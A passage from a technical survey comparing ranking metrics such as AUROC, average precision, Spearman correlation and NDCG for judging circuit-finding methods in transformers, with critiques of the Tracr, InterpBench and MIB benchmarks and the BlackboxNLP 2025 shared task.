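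*Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) removes the shrinkage by dividing the covariance of the ranks by the variance of the true ranks alone. When the truth is binary, the result is 2 × AUROC − 1 for any q. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (Dey and Zipunnikov, 2019) also derives a linear link, but defines Spearman without mid-ranks or a tie correction. At q = 0.01, the coefficient defined this way is about 2.94 for unrelated scores (own arithmetic), so the formula does not apply to Spearman correlations from SciPy.

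Walz and colleagues also prove a link between AUROC and Spearman correlation for graded effects when neither the effects nor the scores have ties. Suppose a researcher labels the effects above a threshold important, computes AUROC, and repeats this for every possible threshold. A weighted average of these AUROCs equals (Spearman + 1)/2. The weight is 6α(1 − α), where α is the share of components labeled unimportant, so thresholds that label about half the components important count most. All the thresholds that label 1% of components or fewer as important together get just 0.03% of the weight (own arithmetic). When measurement noise breaks the ties among 990 zeros, Spearman falls almost to zero because nearly all the weight goes to thresholds that separate these zeros from one another by noise alone.

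### The chance level of AP

Scores unrelated to the effects have an average AUROC of 0.5 on any task. Their expected AP is about q, which varies by task, because the expected precision at any depth in a randomly ordered list is q. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) simulated 100 sets of random predictions at each of many class ratios. The area under the precision-recall curve, which AP approximates, rose roughly in line with the share of positives.

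With few important components, random AP is noticeably higher than q, because one of them may land near the top by luck. For m important components among n, the exact average is

[H + (m − 1)(n − H)/(n − 1)] ÷ n,

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For ten among 1,000 this is 0.016, not 0.010 (own arithmetic).

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M4 — Sensitivity*, a set of guidelines for circuit research, sets the random baseline at the ratio of circuit heads to all heads. This gives 0.18 for the 26 indirect-object heads among GPT-2 small's 144, and 0.035 for a circuit of five heads. The exact average APs over random orderings are 0.21 and 0.065. Method A's AP of 0.21 is about 12 times the chance level on its own task, but the same value on the 26 heads would be no better than random ordering (own arithmetic).

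Counting heads separately at each word position reduces the share of items in Wang and colleagues' circuit from 18% to 1.1%, which lowers the precision expected by chance. Suppose a method selects 90% of the important items and 2% of the unimportant ones under both ways of counting. Its point on the ROC curve stays the same, but its precision falls from 91% for whole heads to 33% for heads counted by position (own arithmetic).

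AUROC is unreliable when few components are important, even though its chance baseline is fixed at 0.5. In simulations by Hermary and colleagues, the AUROC of random scores varied much more between runs than the other measures they tested, and they warn that a lucky run could score about 0.75. When scores are unrelated to importance, the standard deviation of AUROC is 0.09 with ten important components among 1,000 and 0.13 with five important heads among 144 (own arithmetic). An AUROC of 0.7 for a five-head circuit is therefore weak evidence that the scores beat chance.

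Mechanistic Validity requires an AUROC of at least 0.85 and an area under the precision-recall curve above the random baseline. Methods A and B both pass, so the standard doesn't help a researcher choose between them. When five heads are important, the paper describes a precision-recall area of 0.40 as excellent. A method can reach an AP of 0.42 by ranking two of those heads first and the other three last, below all 139 unimportant ones. Its AUROC would be 0.40, worse than chance (own arithmetic). The paper's advice on the same page to report both measures is therefore sound.

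### The dispute over precision-recall

Many researchers hold that precision-recall measures are better than AUROC when positives are rare. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an early argument for this view. The ROC curve divides false positives by the number of negatives, so when negatives are abundant, a large increase in false positives barely moves the curve. Precision compares false positives with true positives, so it drops sharply. On a cancer-detection dataset, two algorithms looked similar and close to optimal on ROC curves, but the precision-recall curves showed that one was clearly better and that both had much room to improve.

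Davis and Goadrich also prove that one method's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore rank the methods differently only if the methods' curves cross, as those of Methods A and B do. Their own example has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One method ranks more than half of the positives near the top and has an AUROC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514. The other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but a precision-recall area of only 0.038.

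Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. They tested five programs on 13,555 stretches of a worm's genome, 111 of which contained genes for microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC (0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder had the highest precision-recall area (0.106, against 0.054 for RNAmicro). Both precision-recall areas are low, although the chance level was only about 0.008 (own arithmetic). In their simulations, two classifiers both had an AUROC of 0.8, although one placed far more positives at the top of its list.

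McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the conclusion that imbalance by itself makes the precision-recall area the better measure. For each important component, let F be the share of unimportant components that score above it, and S the share of all components that score at least as high. Then, in AP's terms, their result is

AUROC = 1 − average of F

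AP = 1 − (1 − q) × average of (F ÷ S).

The share q is the same for every method on the task, so it cannot change which method scores best. The measures differ in the division by S, which gives more weight to false positives near the top of the list. Whether they should get more weight depends on how the researcher will use the list.

Suppose we correct one mistake in each list, moving an important component from rank 21 to 20 in Method A's list and from rank 1,000 to 999 in Method B's. Each correction raises AUROC by 0.0001, but the one in A's list raises AP by 0.00024, about 240 times as much as the one in B's (own arithmetic).

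AP usually gains more from the higher of two such corrections. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that it always does, but there are exceptions. If the i-th important component moves from rank r + 1 to rank r, AP rises by i ÷ [r(r + 1)m], where m is the number of important components. This gain is smaller further down the list, but larger when more important components rank above the one that moves. Suppose Method A's tenth important component were at rank 31, just below an unimportant one. Correcting that swap would raise AP by 0.0011, more than four times the gain from the swap at ranks 20 and 21 (own arithmetic).

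They recommend AUROC when missed positives are a serious problem or when nobody knows how people will use the scores, and the precision-recall area when false positives are a serious problem, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising drug candidates. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the precision-recall area is better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The most common citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who argued for looking at the curves but not for comparing the areas under them.

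The reply is right about imbalance, but that doesn't make AUROC a good default for patching. A researcher with thirty runs will see 3% of a list of 1,000, and AUROC depends heavily on the other 97%. Method B loses 0.10 of AUROC because of one component at rank 1,000, and it would still lose 0.05 if that component were at rank 505, which is equally out of reach (own arithmetic). Rare positives matter here because researchers looking for them can usually test only a limited number of components. When that number, k, is known, precision or recall at k measures what the researcher will find more directly than the area under either curve.

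McDermott and colleagues raise a further objection for lists that mix different kinds of items. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, and repeatedly chose the change that most improved the overall precision-recall area. The group with more positives benefited much more, and in one version the other group got worse. When they chose changes by AUROC, both groups improved together. Something similar could happen if a researcher pools attention heads, which are often important, with neurons, which rarely are. A higher AP for the pool might then reflect better scores for heads alone. Computing AP separately for heads and neurons would show whether it does.

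*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a medical imaging paper on software for detecting early cancer of the esophagus, cites the reply for the view that neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve is always preferable. The paper adds that neither area shows how many false alarms a doctor would face in practice.

### Correcting AP for density

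Two proposals try to make precision-recall results comparable across tasks. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, start from the lowest possible score. Even a list with every important component at the bottom has some precision once it reaches them. With m important and u unimportant components, the minimum is

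minimum AP = (1/m) × Σ i/(i + u), for i from 1 to m.

"Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation" normalizes the area under the precision-recall curve by subtracting the minimum possible area and dividing by the maximum minus the minimum, so the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. It recommends averaging these normalized values when a study covers several tasks, because tasks with many positives have a higher minimum area, which raises their unnormalized scores whatever the method. For example, removing negatives until positives make up 50% of the data instead of 1% raises the minimum area by about 0.3.

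The same correction barely changes AP on very sparse tasks. With ten important components among 1,000, the minimum AP is 0.0055, so the scores for Methods A and B stay at 0.20 and 0.90. The correction also doesn't equalize the chance level, since random ordering still averages 0.12 on the 26 heads and 0.01 on the 1,000 components after normalization (own arithmetic).

Subtracting the random average instead, and dividing by 1 minus that average, would give random ordering an average score of 0 on every task. Boyd and colleagues considered a correction of this kind but rejected it because the lowest possible score would then vary between tasks and could be negative. This drawback seems minor for importance scores, since a negative value means that a method did worse than random ordering, and few methods come near the worst possible ranking. On this scale, Method A scores 0.19 and Method B scores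 0.90 (own arithmetic).

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object to averaging precision at all. They argue that precision is a ratio whose natural average is harmonic, as in the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They replace both axes of the curve:

precision gain = 1 − [q/(1 − q)] × (false positives ÷ true positives)

recall gain = 1 − [q/(1 − q)] × (missed positives ÷ true positives).

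A gain of 0 means that precision or recall equals q, and a gain of 1 means that it is perfect. In a comparison of 30 models on each of 886 tasks, the model with the largest area under the new curve differed from the one with the largest ordinary precision-recall area on 24% of tasks. The best models by ordinary precision-recall area and by AUROC differed on 29%.

The new area has a serious weakness when important components are rare and few. With ten among 1,000, recall gain reaches 0.91 as soon as a method finds its first important component, so the rank of that component determines most of the area. Method B gets nearly 1, while Method A gets −0.02 even though it finds all ten components in its first thirty (own arithmetic). Method A's score is slightly below that of a method whose precision stays at chance level throughout. Flach and Kull's correction is better suited to tasks with hundreds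 of important components.

### Tied scores

AP and precision at k assume a complete ordering, which a method doesn't provide if it gives many components a score of exactly zero. Suppose a method gives positive scores to four of the ten important components and zero to the other 996 components. Its top ten then consists of those four and six from the tied group. Precision at 10 is 1.0 if the software puts the six remaining important components first in the tied group, and 0.4 if it puts them last.

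McSherry and Najork (2008), in *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores*, met this problem when ranking web pages by simple features such as the number of incoming links. Different orderings of tied pages changed the results enough to alter which features ranked higher. Their solution is to average over all possible orderings, which they do with a formula instead of listing them. For precision at k, it is

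[R + (k − t) × r/s] ÷ k,

where t is the number of items above the tied group that contains rank k, R is the number of those items that are important, s is the size of the tied group and r is the number of important items in it. In the example, this is [4 + 6 × 6/996] ÷ 10, or 0.40. They derive a similar formula for AP, and applying it to a list in which every item ties gives the random average above.

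AP varies even more with the treatment of ties (own arithmetic):

| Treatment of the 996 tied components | AP, or area under the curve |
| --- | --- |
| Important components last | 0.40 |
| Whole group as one cut-off (scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*) | 0.41 |
| Average over all orderings | 0.42 |
| Straight line across the group on the precision-recall plot | 0.70 |
| Important components first | 1.00 |

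Davis and Goadrich had already described the error of drawing a straight line between two cut-offs. Precision falls along a curve between them because false positives accumulate faster than true positives. In their example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, the straight line gives an area of 0.50 and the correct curve gives 0.031.

Some software still makes this error. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, used ten popular tools to score a classifier that labelled each blood cell only yes or no. The tools returned six different precision-recall areas, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a contest to predict premature births, one of the 13 teams came first under some calculations and last under others. One tool broke ties by the order of the input file. Most of the tools gave the same AUROC, because counting a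 tie as half a correct pair leaves no choice about how to handle ties. Chen and colleagues advise authors to name the tool, its version and its method of calculation. Users of scikit-learn also need to be careful, because the library gives them the option of drawing the straight line.

Ties in the true effects cause a similar problem for measures such as the recall of the ten largest effects, which Zhang and colleagues report. If only six effects are non-zero, software must fill the other four places in the top ten with arbitrary zeros. Among 1,000 components, a method that ranks all six correctly would then have an average recall of 0.60 (own arithmetic). Limiting k to the number of non-zero effects avoids this.

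### What labels leave out

With yes-or-no labels, a component just above the threshold counts as much as the most influential one. Suppose the ten true effects are again one of size 10 and nine of size 0.5. Method B has the same AUROC, AP and precision at 10 whether it misses the largest component or one of the small ones. But its top nine components account for 31% of the total effect if it misses the largest, and 97% if it misses a small one (own arithmetic). Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because all components above any single threshold count equally.

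Walz and colleagues criticize turning graded outcomes into two classes just to make AUROC usable. One alternative they discuss, the C index, is the probability that the scores rank two items correctly, given that their true values differ. The C index takes the order among important components into account, but as with Kendall's coefficient, that order has little effect on the result when effects are sparse.

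Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search-engine research, uses size directly. It divides each item's value by a factor that grows with the item's rank, adds up the results, and divides that total by the total for the ideal ordering. McSherry and Najork handle tied scores by giving each tied item the average value of its group. With the absolute effect as the value and the logarithm of rank + 1 as the factor, Method B scores 0.99 if it misses a small effect and 0.27 if it misses the largest. Method A also scores 0.27 if it puts the ten in the right order (own arithmetic). The logarithm is a convention, though, and it gives an effect at rank 1,000 a tenth of the credit it would get at rank 1, even if the researcher stops after thirty runs.

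## Controlled experiments: known-circuit models and public benchmarks

Label-based measures such as AUROC and average precision require a correct list of the important components, which nobody has for an ordinary language model. Some researchers therefore build small networks whose circuits they fix in advance. Others use no labels and instead replace every component a method did not select, then test whether the network can still do the task. The two approaches can rank the same methods very differently.

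### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in GPT-2 and most other language models. The programs are written in a language called RASP. A RASP operation on one position at a time becomes a block of neurons (an MLP), and an operation that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head.

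One example program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program, in which the letters feed into a variable for "is this an x?", which feeds into the running fraction.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers, so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on.
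5. It reserves separate directions for each variable in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The program needs only one attention head and one MLP, but the compiled model has four layers because attention and MLP layers must alternate, starting with attention. The first and last layers add zero to the running total on every input, so their true effect is zero whether a researcher replaces their output with its value on another input, its average, or zero.

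These labels are as reliable as possible, but they make an easy test because the unused layers are shared zeros for attribution patching. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) recovered the circuits of two Tracr models perfectly by learning which edges to keep. Once several methods score perfectly on such models, their scores can't be used to rank them.

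### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, wanted known circuits in networks that look more like ordinary trained ones. They take a compiled Tracr model, assign each of its working parts to a head or MLP in a new transformer with some spare heads, and train the new network with three penalties:

- The first applies when the network gives a wrong answer on an unaltered input.
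- The second applies after the same swap in both networks. The researchers replace a circuit component's activation with its value on a second input, do the same to the matching part of the compiled model, and penalize any difference between the two outputs.
- The third covers components outside the circuit. The researchers swap in an outside component's activation from a second input and penalize the network if it no longer gives the correct answer for the first.

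The first two penalties come from an earlier method, interchange intervention training. Gupta and colleagues added the third because the earlier method never tests the components outside the circuit, so those components can perform part of the computation. When they trained networks without the third penalty, some of these components had large effects on the output.

The collection contains 86 networks, 85 of which implement compiled programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from an existing set called TracrBench. The last network implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The paper evaluates 16 of the program-based networks and the indirect-object network. The other 69 were added later.

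To check how realistic the networks were, the researchers ran a circuit-finding method at many thresholds on InterpBench, Tracr and ordinarily trained networks. At each threshold, they replaced the rejected components with averages and measured the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the average correlation with the accuracies of ordinarily trained networks was 0.80 for InterpBench networks and 0.57 for Tracr models.

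### Five methods on sixteen networks

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 program-based networks to compare five methods by AUROC over edges. ACDC works backwards from the output, patching each edge in turn and deleting those whose effect falls below a threshold. Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which nodes to keep, and a second version does the same for edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the original and replacement values, which reduces the error of a linear estimate based on a single gradient.

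| Comparison | p-value | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC against node SP | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| ACDC against edge SP | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| ACDC against EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| ACDC against EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |
| Edge SP against EAP | 0.00003 | 0.89 |
| Edge SP against EAP-IG | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The effect size uses the AUROC formula to compare 16 results from one method with 16 from the other, so 0.5 means neither method tends to score higher.

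The second row looks odd because an effect size of 0.54 is close to chance, yet the p-value is below 0.05. The paper names the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which treats the two sets of results as independent. With 16 results in each set, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7 for this effect size. The reported values fit a paired test instead, which compares the two methods on each network. The lowest value, 0.00003, is 2/2¹⁶, the smallest that a two-sided signed-rank test on 16 pairs can produce, and it would mean that edge SP beat EAP on every network (own arithmetic). On this reading, ACDC's advantage over edge SP is fairly consistent but small compared with the differences between networks. The advantage would also not be significant after a standard correction for the paper's ten comparisons, which lowers the cut-off to 0.005.

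ACDC clearly beats node SP and EAP. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the difference between them is not significant. This conclusion is too strong, since a test on 16 networks can easily miss a moderate difference.

EAP may have done poorly partly because of how the researchers trained the networks. They trained until every swap on the validation data gave the intended result, and then found that the gradients were very small. They suggest this as a reason gradient-based methods did badly, although EAP-IG also uses gradients and did well.

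### Labels that depend on the replacement

The third penalty applies only when swapping an outside component's activation changes the answer, so a component that always contributes the same amount is never penalized, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the circuit supplies 3x while a component outside it always outputs 2. Replacing that component's activation with its activation from another input, or with its average, changes nothing because both values are 2. Setting it to zero lowers every output by 2. Labeling the component "unimportant" is therefore correct for the first two replacements and wrong for the third.

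The researchers measured this by altering one component at a time and recording the share of outputs that changed. For most networks the labels held up reasonably well under all three replacements, but for two they did not:

| Network and replacement | Circuit components | Outside components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bracket counting, another input | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Bracket counting, average | 0.61 to 0.76 | 0.00 |
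| Bracket counting, zero | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.00 to 1.00, median 0.75 |
| Spam detection, another input | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Spam detection, average | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Spam detection, zero | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.10 |

In the spam detector, setting circuit components to zero changed no outputs, while doing the same to at least one component outside the circuit changed 10% of them. A method that measured the effects of zeroing perfectly would therefore get an AUROC slightly below 0.5 against these labels (own arithmetic). The score would be low because the labels record whether a component belongs to the circuit, not whether zeroing it changes outputs.

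Gupta and colleagues say the zeroing results may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, but they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can push a network into states it never normally reaches. Either way, a benchmark needs to state which replacement its labels assume.

Labels based on single replacements can also fail when many components change together. When the researchers replaced all the outside components with averages at once, accuracy stayed at 100% on two of the 16 networks but fell to 53% on the bracket counter and to 0% on the network that computes the fraction of x's. The 0% is partly due to a strict error tolerance of 0.05, and accuracy rises to 84% with a tolerance of 0.25. Training had altered only one outside component at a time, so the others could compensate. For the 69 later networks, the researchers altered about half the outside components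 together, chosen at random, to discourage this compensation.

### ACDC's original evaluation

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023, before InterpBench existed, and computed AUROC against two Tracr programs and against circuits traced by hand in trained models, including Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. Later researchers disagree about what the results showed. Gupta and colleagues describe the AUROCs of ACDC and subnetwork probing as very similar across tasks, while Bhaskar and colleagues cite the same evaluation as evidence that pruning methods like subnetwork probing perform much worse than ACDC.

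The hand-traced labels were a weak standard. Gupta and colleagues altered each component of GPT-2 small on 10,000 indirect-object sentences. Altering the median circuit component changed 1.4% of the outputs, compared with 0.8% for the median component outside the circuit, and some outside components had larger effects than some in the circuit. Altering the first-layer MLP changed 99.9% of outputs, but Wang and colleagues had not studied it, and ACDC's evaluation did not count it as part of the circuit. Correctly giving this component the highest score would have lowered a method's AUROC.

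### MIB and its two faithfulness scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests methods on trained models without known circuits, namely GPT-2 small and three larger models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colors, and school science questions. The team also trained one small indirect-object network with the InterpBench method. They note that a known circuit would let them compute precision and recall, but they report only AUROC for this network.

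For the trained models, they keep the edges that a method ranks highest, replace all the others with their values on a second, contrasting prompt, and compute faithfulness:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] ÷ [m(N) − m(∅)].

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the contrasting one, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the behavior, and 1 means it matches the full network.

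The team repeats this for circuits of different sizes and plots faithfulness against the share of edges kept. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If the circuits matched the full network at every size, CPR would be about 1 and CMD would be 0.

CPR has no upper limit. A circuit that omits components that lower the right answer's score can give that answer a larger margin than the full network does, so its faithfulness exceeds 1. On the indirect-object task with Gemma, one version of EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits below full size had an average faithfulness of about 3.9 (own arithmetic). Such circuits may be useful to a researcher looking for the components that help with a task, but they describe the whole model's behavior poorly, and CMD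 penalizes the excess.

Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed score to compute CPR and by absolute score to compute CMD. A method's CPR and CMD are therefore usually measured on different circuits, even though both come from the same scores.

### How the size grid weights the result

MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of edges), joins the points with straight lines and computes the area. Each stretch of the curve counts in proportion to its width, so the part below 5% of edges gets only about 5% of the weight, even though it contains five of the ten sizes (own arithmetic).

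| Share of edges kept | Share of the area |
| --- | --- |
| 50% to 100% | 50% |
| 20% to 50% | 30% |
| 10% to 20% | 10% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% |
| below 1% | 1% |

Faithfulness at the 50% point has a weight of 0.40, and faithfulness on the full network, which is 1 for every method, has a weight of 0.25. If random circuits recovered nothing at any size up to half the edges, they would get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Mueller and colleagues report these values for random scores on GPT-2 small, so a CPR of 0.28 is almost no better than random.

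The weighting hides differences between small circuits. Suppose one method's faithfulness jumps from 0 to 1 at 1% of edges and another's at 5%. The first method's circuit is a fifth the size of the second's, but their CPRs are 0.99 and 0.97, a difference of 0.0275 before rounding. Their CMDs are 0.007 and 0.034. A method would lose the same 0.0275 if its circuits were perfect at every size except 50%, where they fell short by 7%. Plotting faithfulness against the logarithm of circuit size and dividing the area under the curve by the width of the plot would raise the difference between the two methods to 0.22 (own arithmetic).

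Researchers often want small circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits with 0.04% of the edges of CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model, that matched its performance on a logic task. MIB's grid of circuit sizes starts at 0.1%, so its scores would not distinguish a method that found a 0.04% circuit from one that needed 0.1% of the edges.

### Method rankings on AUROC, CMD and CPR

The table gives AUROC for MIB's known-circuit network and the two faithfulness scores for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The patching methods use replacement activations from a contrasting prompt unless the method's name indicates otherwise.

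| Method | AUROC | CMD | CPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EAP, optimized activations | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 |
| Neuron attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Neuron attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
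| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Exact edge patching measures every edge's effect instead of estimating it. It is the best method in the table on CMD and CPR but the worst on AUROC, below even random scores. When random scores are excluded, the rankings by CMD and CPR have a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with each other, and each has a correlation of −0.03 with the ranking by AUROC (own arithmetic).

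The cause could be the measure or the network. Mueller and colleagues do not report CMD or CPR for the known-circuit network, and GPT-2 small lacks the complete set of labels needed to compute AUROC. Computing all three scores on the known-circuit network would help separate the two explanations.

They offer two possible reasons why exact patching does not always come first. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Neither fully explains an AUROC of 0.28. Noise alone would give a value near 0.5, and reversing this ranking would give 0.72. One possible cause is a signed ranking that puts circuit edges with negative effects at the bottom.

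The smaller AUROC differences mean little because they come from a single network. Random scores should average an AUROC of 0.5 but had 0.44 on this network, and that gap is larger than the one between EAP (0.73) and its two variants (0.77 and 0.78).

CMD and CPR can also rank methods differently on the same model. On Llama's multiple-choice task, neuron attribution patching with integrated gradients has the highest CPR of the seven methods tested, 1.87, but the second-worst CMD, 0.33. EAP-IG with steps between inputs has a lower CPR, 1.05, but a better CMD, 0.14.

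### Which replacement wins under which test

Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with three kinds of replacement activation: activations from the contrasting prompt (counterfactual), average activations (mean), and fixed values they trained to harm the model's performance as little as possible ("optimal").

Counterfactual replacements had a better CMD than mean replacements on all 11 combinations of model and task, and a better CPR on nine. The size of the advantage varied widely. On the indirect-object task, the CMDs for counterfactual, mean and optimal replacements were 0.03, 0.29 and 0.30 with GPT-2 small, but 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 with Qwen. Qwen's CPR on the same task was worse with counterfactual replacements (0.26) than with mean (0.71) or optimal (0.70) ones.

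These results do not show that counterfactual replacements find better circuits in general. The benchmark always tests circuits with counterfactual replacements, so a method that also finds circuits with them has an advantage. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this result for that reason. A fairer comparison would test each set of circuits under all three replacements, giving nine results instead of three. If every method did best under its own replacement, the choice of replacement would depend on the researcher's question.

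### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. It concludes that there was no clear winner and the best method seems to depend on the metric.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask. Across three model-task combinations, average CPR rose from 1.59 for the EAP-IG baseline to 1.83, while CMD stayed at 0.03. One reason may be that they tuned the learned mask to minimize CMD − CPR. CPR differences of several tenths were common, while CMD differences were often only hundredths, so this objective depends mostly on CPR.

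In another entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they used them to choose edges. They recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the training data and found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on indirect objects, and 6.5% in Qwen on multiple choice, changed sign between resamples. Removing edges with unstable scores had opposite effects on the two metrics. For Qwen on indirect objects, CPR improved from 2.26 to 2.62, but CMD worsened from 0.025 to 0.285. The team therefore chose techniques separately for each metric. Even then, each choice beat the baseline on only four of six test combinations, mostly by small margins.

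Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the usual greedy selection with an exact optimizer, which picks the set of edges with the highest total score. In early experiments, the totals were much higher, but the circuits were not much more faithful. They take this as a sign that the scores differ from the edges' true importance. Since faithfulness depends on edges acting together, even perfect measurements of single edges might not identify the best circuit.

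The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On the indirect-object task, this method's CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 small, among the best results, but 0.57 for Qwen, not far from the 0.72 for random scores. A method tested only on GPT-2 small may therefore fail on another model doing the same task.

Some of the reported gains depend on which test set supplies the baseline. In their results table, Arad and colleagues give EAP-IG a CPR of 1.63 for Qwen on indirect objects and state that all results come from the private test set. Mueller and colleagues list 1.63 as the public-set result and 1.73 as the private-set result. Two entries scored 1.71 on the private set, which appears to be an improvement over 1.63 but a slight loss against 1.73.

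MIB's online leaderboard adds another distortion when it combines results on different scales. It passes each result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, then averages them. CMDs of 0.01 and 0.03 become 0.5025 and 0.5075, so a difference that could reflect a fivefold gap in circuit size almost disappears (own arithmetic).

### What known circuits leave open

Known-circuit networks mostly test whether a method can separate large effects from zero. In most of InterpBench's 16 networks, swapping the activation of a component in the circuit changed every output, while swapping that of a component outside it changed none or almost none. GPT-2 small has no such gap on the indirect-object task. A good AUROC on InterpBench is therefore little evidence of how well a method orders many weak effects or handles components near a threshold.

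Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are small and perform one task each, but argue that a method that fails on them will also fail on the largest language models. EAP's results give reason to doubt this. EAP did poorly on InterpBench, possibly because the gradients there are unusually small, but its CMD on Llama's indirect-object task was 0.01, level with the best methods in MIB.

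InterpBench's labels also specify what each attention head does, but not what each part inside the head contributes. Training can produce a head that selects which words to read, one that changes what it copies from them, or one that does both. The researchers therefore count a whole head as found if a method selects any part of it, and their labels cannot test claims about individual parts of a head.

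A harder problem is that a task can have more than one valid circuit. In a LessWrong post from a research training program, Niels and Iván construct several examples. In one, component A does half of a task, and either B1 or B2 can do the other half. Normally B1 does it and suppresses B2, which acts as a backup like the backup components in GPT-2 small. A performs the task perfectly with either B1 or B2.

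Patching one component at a time would miss both circuits, because removing B1 or B2 alone has no effect. Only A has a nonzero effect, and A by itself does only half the task.

Labels don't solve this if they name just one of the valid circuits. Suppose a network has 100 components and two valid circuits, A with B1 and A with B2, but the answer key lists only A and B1. A method that ranks A and B2 first and B1 last gets an AUROC of 0.50. The same ranking would get 1 if the key listed A and B2 instead, and 0.67 if it listed all three (own arithmetic).

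In a second example, component A does the whole task, while two others always output −1 and +1 and cancel out. Setting either of those two to zero ruins the output, but setting both to zero changes nothing. A alone and all three components together both pass the tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality that Wang and colleagues proposed for the indirect-object circuit. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to respond similarly when the same parts are removed from both, and minimality requires every component to matter in at least one setting. If a researcher treats the −1 and +1 components as a single unit, the larger circuit is no longer minimal, although the network has not changed.

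When researchers know all the valid circuits, they can score a method against each one and report the best result. Faithfulness scores don't need such a list, since A with B1 and A with B2 would both get the maximum score. But someone who wanted to disable the second half of the task would have to remove both B1 and B2, and neither circuit includes both.

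## Direct comparisons: estimated scores against measured effects in trained models

A researcher can check attribution patching in an ordinary trained model without knowing the model's circuit, by running activation patching on the same components and comparing the estimated effects with the measured ones. How accurate attribution patching appears depends on which components the researcher measures and on whether the statistic mainly reflects the few large effects or the many small ones.

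### A correction for curvature

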